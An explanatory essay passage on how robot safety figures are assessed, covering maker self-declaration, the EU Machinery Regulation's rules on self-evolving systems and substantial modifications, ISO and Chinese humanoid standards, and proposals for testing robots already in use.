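The maker is in many ways best placed to measure a robot. It knows which pose puts the most load on the brakes, it has the source code, and it can test every arm on the production line. An outside laboratory may get one robot for a few weeks. If the maker issued new software every month, the laboratory would have to finish each assessment before the next release.

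Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that Peggy Johnson, who runs the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, has urged US policymakers to prefer voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks to binding regulation. It adds that Agility has a commercial interest in the outcome.

Independent testing is useful because the maker gains from a favourable figure. If the counter arm's maker declared a stopping time of 0.2 s instead of 0.3 s, the required separation would fall from 1.23 m to 0.99 m. The arm would stop less often for people walking past, get more done and probably sell better. The maker could get the lower figure from real tests by using new brakes and a light load, or by reporting the average of ten stops instead of the slowest.

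Demonstrations are even less reliable than declared figures. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) points out that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot can do in ideal conditions. He interviewed Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who thinks makers should have to show how their robots learn from failures. Companies that sell data services would benefit from this requirement, but the point about demonstrations is sound.

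An assessor can probably trust a declaration more when other people can easily check it. Anyone with a phone that films 240 frames a second can time a stop to within about 4 ms, so a maker who exaggerates how quickly its robot stops is likely to get caught. The rate at which a robot fails to detect people is much harder to check, because measuring it takes thousands of trials with people approaching in varied clothing and lighting, which no household will run. Independent testing is therefore most valuable for the error rates of trained networks and least valuable for masses, speeds and times.

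### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, relies mainly on the maker to do the checking. It may not apply to the counter arm, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. It is unclear from the text whether a robot arm on a kitchen worktop is a household appliance. Suppose the maker also sells the arm to cafés, where this exclusion wouldn't apply.

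For most machines, the maker assesses the risks, compiles a technical file, declares "on its sole responsibility" that the machine meets the requirements, and attaches the CE mark. The file contains the risk assessment, design calculations and test results. If an autonomous machine's safety depends on sensor data, the file also has to describe the system's "capabilities and limitations" where appropriate, and how the maker tested it. This is close to a legal requirement for a capability specification. However, the maker has to show the file to the authorities but not to the buyer.

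The buyer gets only the instructions. These cover the intended use, the remaining risks, the tools that a user may fit and the inspections needed for safety. Where appropriate, they also list the parts that wear out and when to replace them. The maker has to design the machine so that users can test its safety functions, where applicable, and supply any special equipment they need. These rules deal fairly well with worn brakes if the café carries out the tests.

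The regulation requires more detail about noise than about stopping. If a machine produces more than 70 decibels at a workstation, the instructions must give the measured level, its uncertainty, the operating conditions and the measurement method. The general list of what instructions must contain has no similar entry for stopping time or for how often a detector misses someone. A café could therefore get a stopping time with no explanation of how it was measured.

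The arm must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any changes to that software. Its control system keeps a log of safety software versions for five years. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also store data on the decisions of its safety software for one year. These records would be very useful to an assessor, but they exist only so that authorities can check whether the machine complies.

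Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a hypothetical accident where that restriction would matter. A forklift's AI brake fails to recognise a worker, and neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused the failure. The regulation might ensure that a record existed, but it wouldn't entitle either of them to read it.

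### When an outside body must assess the robot

EU law requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, when a safety function depends on a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The counter arm's language model doesn't trigger this requirement because it performs no safety function, but the person detector is a trained network that performs one.

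But the regulation's definitions don't explain "self-evolving". If the term covers every trained network, a notified body has to assess the detector. If it covers only networks that keep learning in use, a built-in detector whose weights never change appears to be exempt, and the maker can declare the whole arm safe without a notified body. Stricter rules make some sense for a network that keeps learning, because its error rate can change after the test. But a fixed detector that misses one person in a thousand is also dangerous, and someone still has to measure that rate.

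A person detector sold separately falls into another category. Its maker can avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has listed as a way to comply with the law.

A maker can involve a notified body through type examination. The body studies the technical file, tests a specimen that the maker provides, and issues a certificate valid for up to five years. The maker then has to report every modification that could affect compliance and get the body's approval for it. This is an advantage over self-declaration for an arm whose software changes often. However, the body examines only a specimen, not the arm in the café, and it can publish its report only if the maker agrees.

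The EU's AI Act was going to impose further requirements, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk rules in 2026, according to Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation. The Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The regulation already has provisions on self-evolving behaviour, so Ståhl and Romani's claim that it currently has no equivalent AI-specific obligations is too strong. But they are right to worry about the AI Act's rules on data governance and bias, which would matter for a person detector trained mostly on images of adults.

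### Which changes require a new assessment

The regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as one only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It happens after the machine reaches the market, by physical or digital means.
- The maker did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

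Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, unless they are modifying their own machine for private use. A café owner who fits a gripper to a robot could therefore take on those duties, but a parent who does the same to their own robot at home would not.

| Change to the café's arm | Likely treatment |
| --- | --- |
| The brakes wear | Not a modification; the maintenance instructions apply |
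| The café fits a gripper that the maker lists | Planned, so not substantial |
| The café fits longer fingers from another company | Substantial if the arm then needs a new protective device and a change to its safety controls |
| The maker updates the software | Depends on what "planned" means |
| The café connects a different language model | Probably not substantial if a new software rule is enough to deal with the risk |
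| The arm writes a new skill | Depends on the task and the kinds of learning that the maker defined before sale |

The definition doesn't state when the maker must have planned the change. If issuing an update counts as planning it, no update from the maker could be a substantial modification. If the maker must have planned it before the sale, a large update could qualify. In either case, a maker with reason to believe that an arm no longer complies must correct it. But a maker who doesn't retest the reaction time after an update may never have such a reason.

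The condition about guards and protective devices creates a bigger gap. It suits changes such as a more powerful motor, which might require a fence around the machine. A new language model is more likely to cause harm through a bad decision, such as handing hot tea to a child. The remedy is a software rule against handing over full cups, but it is doubtful whether such a rule counts as a protective device. The café could therefore replace the component whose behaviour is hardest to predict without needing a new assessment.

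For self-evolving machines, the regulation bans actions beyond the "defined task and movement space". It also requires the maker to prevent any change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The maker's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the kinds of learning the maker intends. An arm that invented "slide" would stay within its movement space. It would also stay within its task if the maker defined the task as "tidying", but not if the maker defined it as the list of five skills. A vague task description therefore helps the maker comply with the regulation but makes it harder to show that the arm is safe.

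### The legal status of ISO 10218:2025

If a maker follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave both parts of ISO 10218:2025 this status on 7 September 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the listing had been uncertain because of a copyright problem that followed a European Court of Justice ruling.

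The status will last only a little over four months, because the listing falls under the old directive and the same decision cancels the whole list on 20 January 2027, when the new regulation takes over. After that, only standards listed under the regulation create the presumption. The European Commission requested such standards in January 2025 in its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025). According to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the European farm machinery association CEMA, each existing standard needs at least a new annex that links it to the regulation.

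Until the Commission lists ISO 10218 again, makers can still use it as evidence, but they must show in the technical file how their robots meet each requirement. Dealers can keep selling robots that makers lawfully placed on the market before the deadline.

None of this helps the counter arm much, since the standard doesn't cover household products. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) states that Part 1 also excludes service robots that the public can approach, so it probably doesn't cover an arm that serves café customers either. Even for factory robots, IBF Solutions notes that a designer who carries out a more thorough risk assessment may depart from the standard's default reliability level for a safety function. The presumption also concerns compliance with the law, and isn't evidence that a particular arm's brakes still work as well as they did when new.

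### Humanoid standards from ISO and China

Makers of humanoids have even less to rely on. Le Fil Robotique summarises a September 2026 guide that reviewed five ISO texts on humanoids and legged mobile robots, none of which had been published. The most relevant to a humanoid in a factory is ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. It had no announced publication date. A new edition of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, was in the final stage of approval. Which standard applies depends on the robot's use, so the same humanoid could fall under one standard on an assembly line and another in a hotel.

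Research hasn't filled the gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, while fewer addressed standards.

The EU could require outside assessment of humanoids before these standards appear. The Commission can add a type of machine to the strictest category if it poses a serious inherent risk and meets one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Humanoids appear to meet both of these conditions, so the decision would depend on how serious their risk is. A 60 kg robot that releases about 500 J when it falls is a good candidate for that category.

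China is moving faster. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan from the industry ministry for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading capabilities. The ministry invited comments until 23 September. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that regulators have already approved six national standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general rules, perception, decision-making, motion control, task operation and simulated testing. A separate document on grading the intelligence of robots has reached the approval stage.

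Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) gives some of the figures, from an interview with E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the motion-control standard.

| Figure | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s |
| Walking speed on flat ground, without a load | Able to reach at least 1 m/s |
| Success at grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% |
| Success at grasping soft or fragile objects | At least 85% |
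| Load in heavy work | At least 15 kg |
| Updates on the state of the robot's body | At least 200 a second |

A shared test with common definitions would be a clear improvement. E says that companies currently count the parcels their robots sort per hour in different ways, so buyers can't compare the numbers. But makers such as Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi helped write the perception standard and will use the test results to sell robots, so they have a reason to prefer tests that their robots can already pass.

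E describes the figures as a floor and not a ceiling, and that limits their use in a safety assessment. Only the first row of the table restricts what a robot may do to a person, and Beijing Daily calls it both a recommended maximum and a safety red line. It is also not low enough to keep contact within the ISO force limits. If a 60 kg humanoid walked into someone's chest at 0.5 m/s with its whole mass behind the contact, the reduced mass would be 24 kg, and the spring model would give a force of

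0.5 × √(24 × 25,000) ≈ 390 N,

compared with a limit of 280 N. The robot would have to slow to about 0.36 m/s.

### Testing robots that are already in use

A published comparison of declared and measured figures would do a lot to settle who should check them. A laboratory could borrow 60 arms of one model, each in use for at least a year, and time how long each takes to stop. It should borrow them from their owners, since a maker could choose its best ones. If all 60 stopped within the declared 0.3 s, the laboratory could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such arms take longer. If six took longer, the true share would probably lie between 4% and 20%, and assessors should then insist on testing each arm.

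The laboratory could make the same comparison for how often detectors miss people, though it would need far more trials. The results might well differ. If makers were accurate about stopping times but optimistic about detectors, regulators could accept the makers' declared stopping times and require outside tests of the detectors.

Some of the data may already exist, because the EU regulation requires makers to test samples of machines on the market when the risks justify it, though it doesn't require them to publish the results. China's draft plan would give humanoids unique identifiers. If regulators linked these to each robot's test results, repairs and software versions, an assessor could look up the robot's current figures instead of relying on the original data sheet.

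Regulators also need a clearer rule on which changes require a new assessment. The rule could depend on which figures a change affects, whether or not the remedy is a guard. The maker would list the figures behind each claim in the safety case, and anyone whose change could push a figure past its margin would have to reassess the claim.

Such a rule would give makers a reason to leave larger margins. If the counter arm's monitor is set to 1.25 m, the arm's stopping time can rise only from 0.30 to 0.31 s before the separation claim fails, so almost any work on the brakes would require a new assessment. At 1.5 m, it could rise to 0.41 s. The arm would stop for people more often, but the café could replace a brake pad without redoing the whole assessment. No calculation gives a margin for the language model's error rate, so every replacement of the model would require new trials. Any skill the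 arm wrote for itself would also have to stay blocked until an engineer had checked it against the existing rules.
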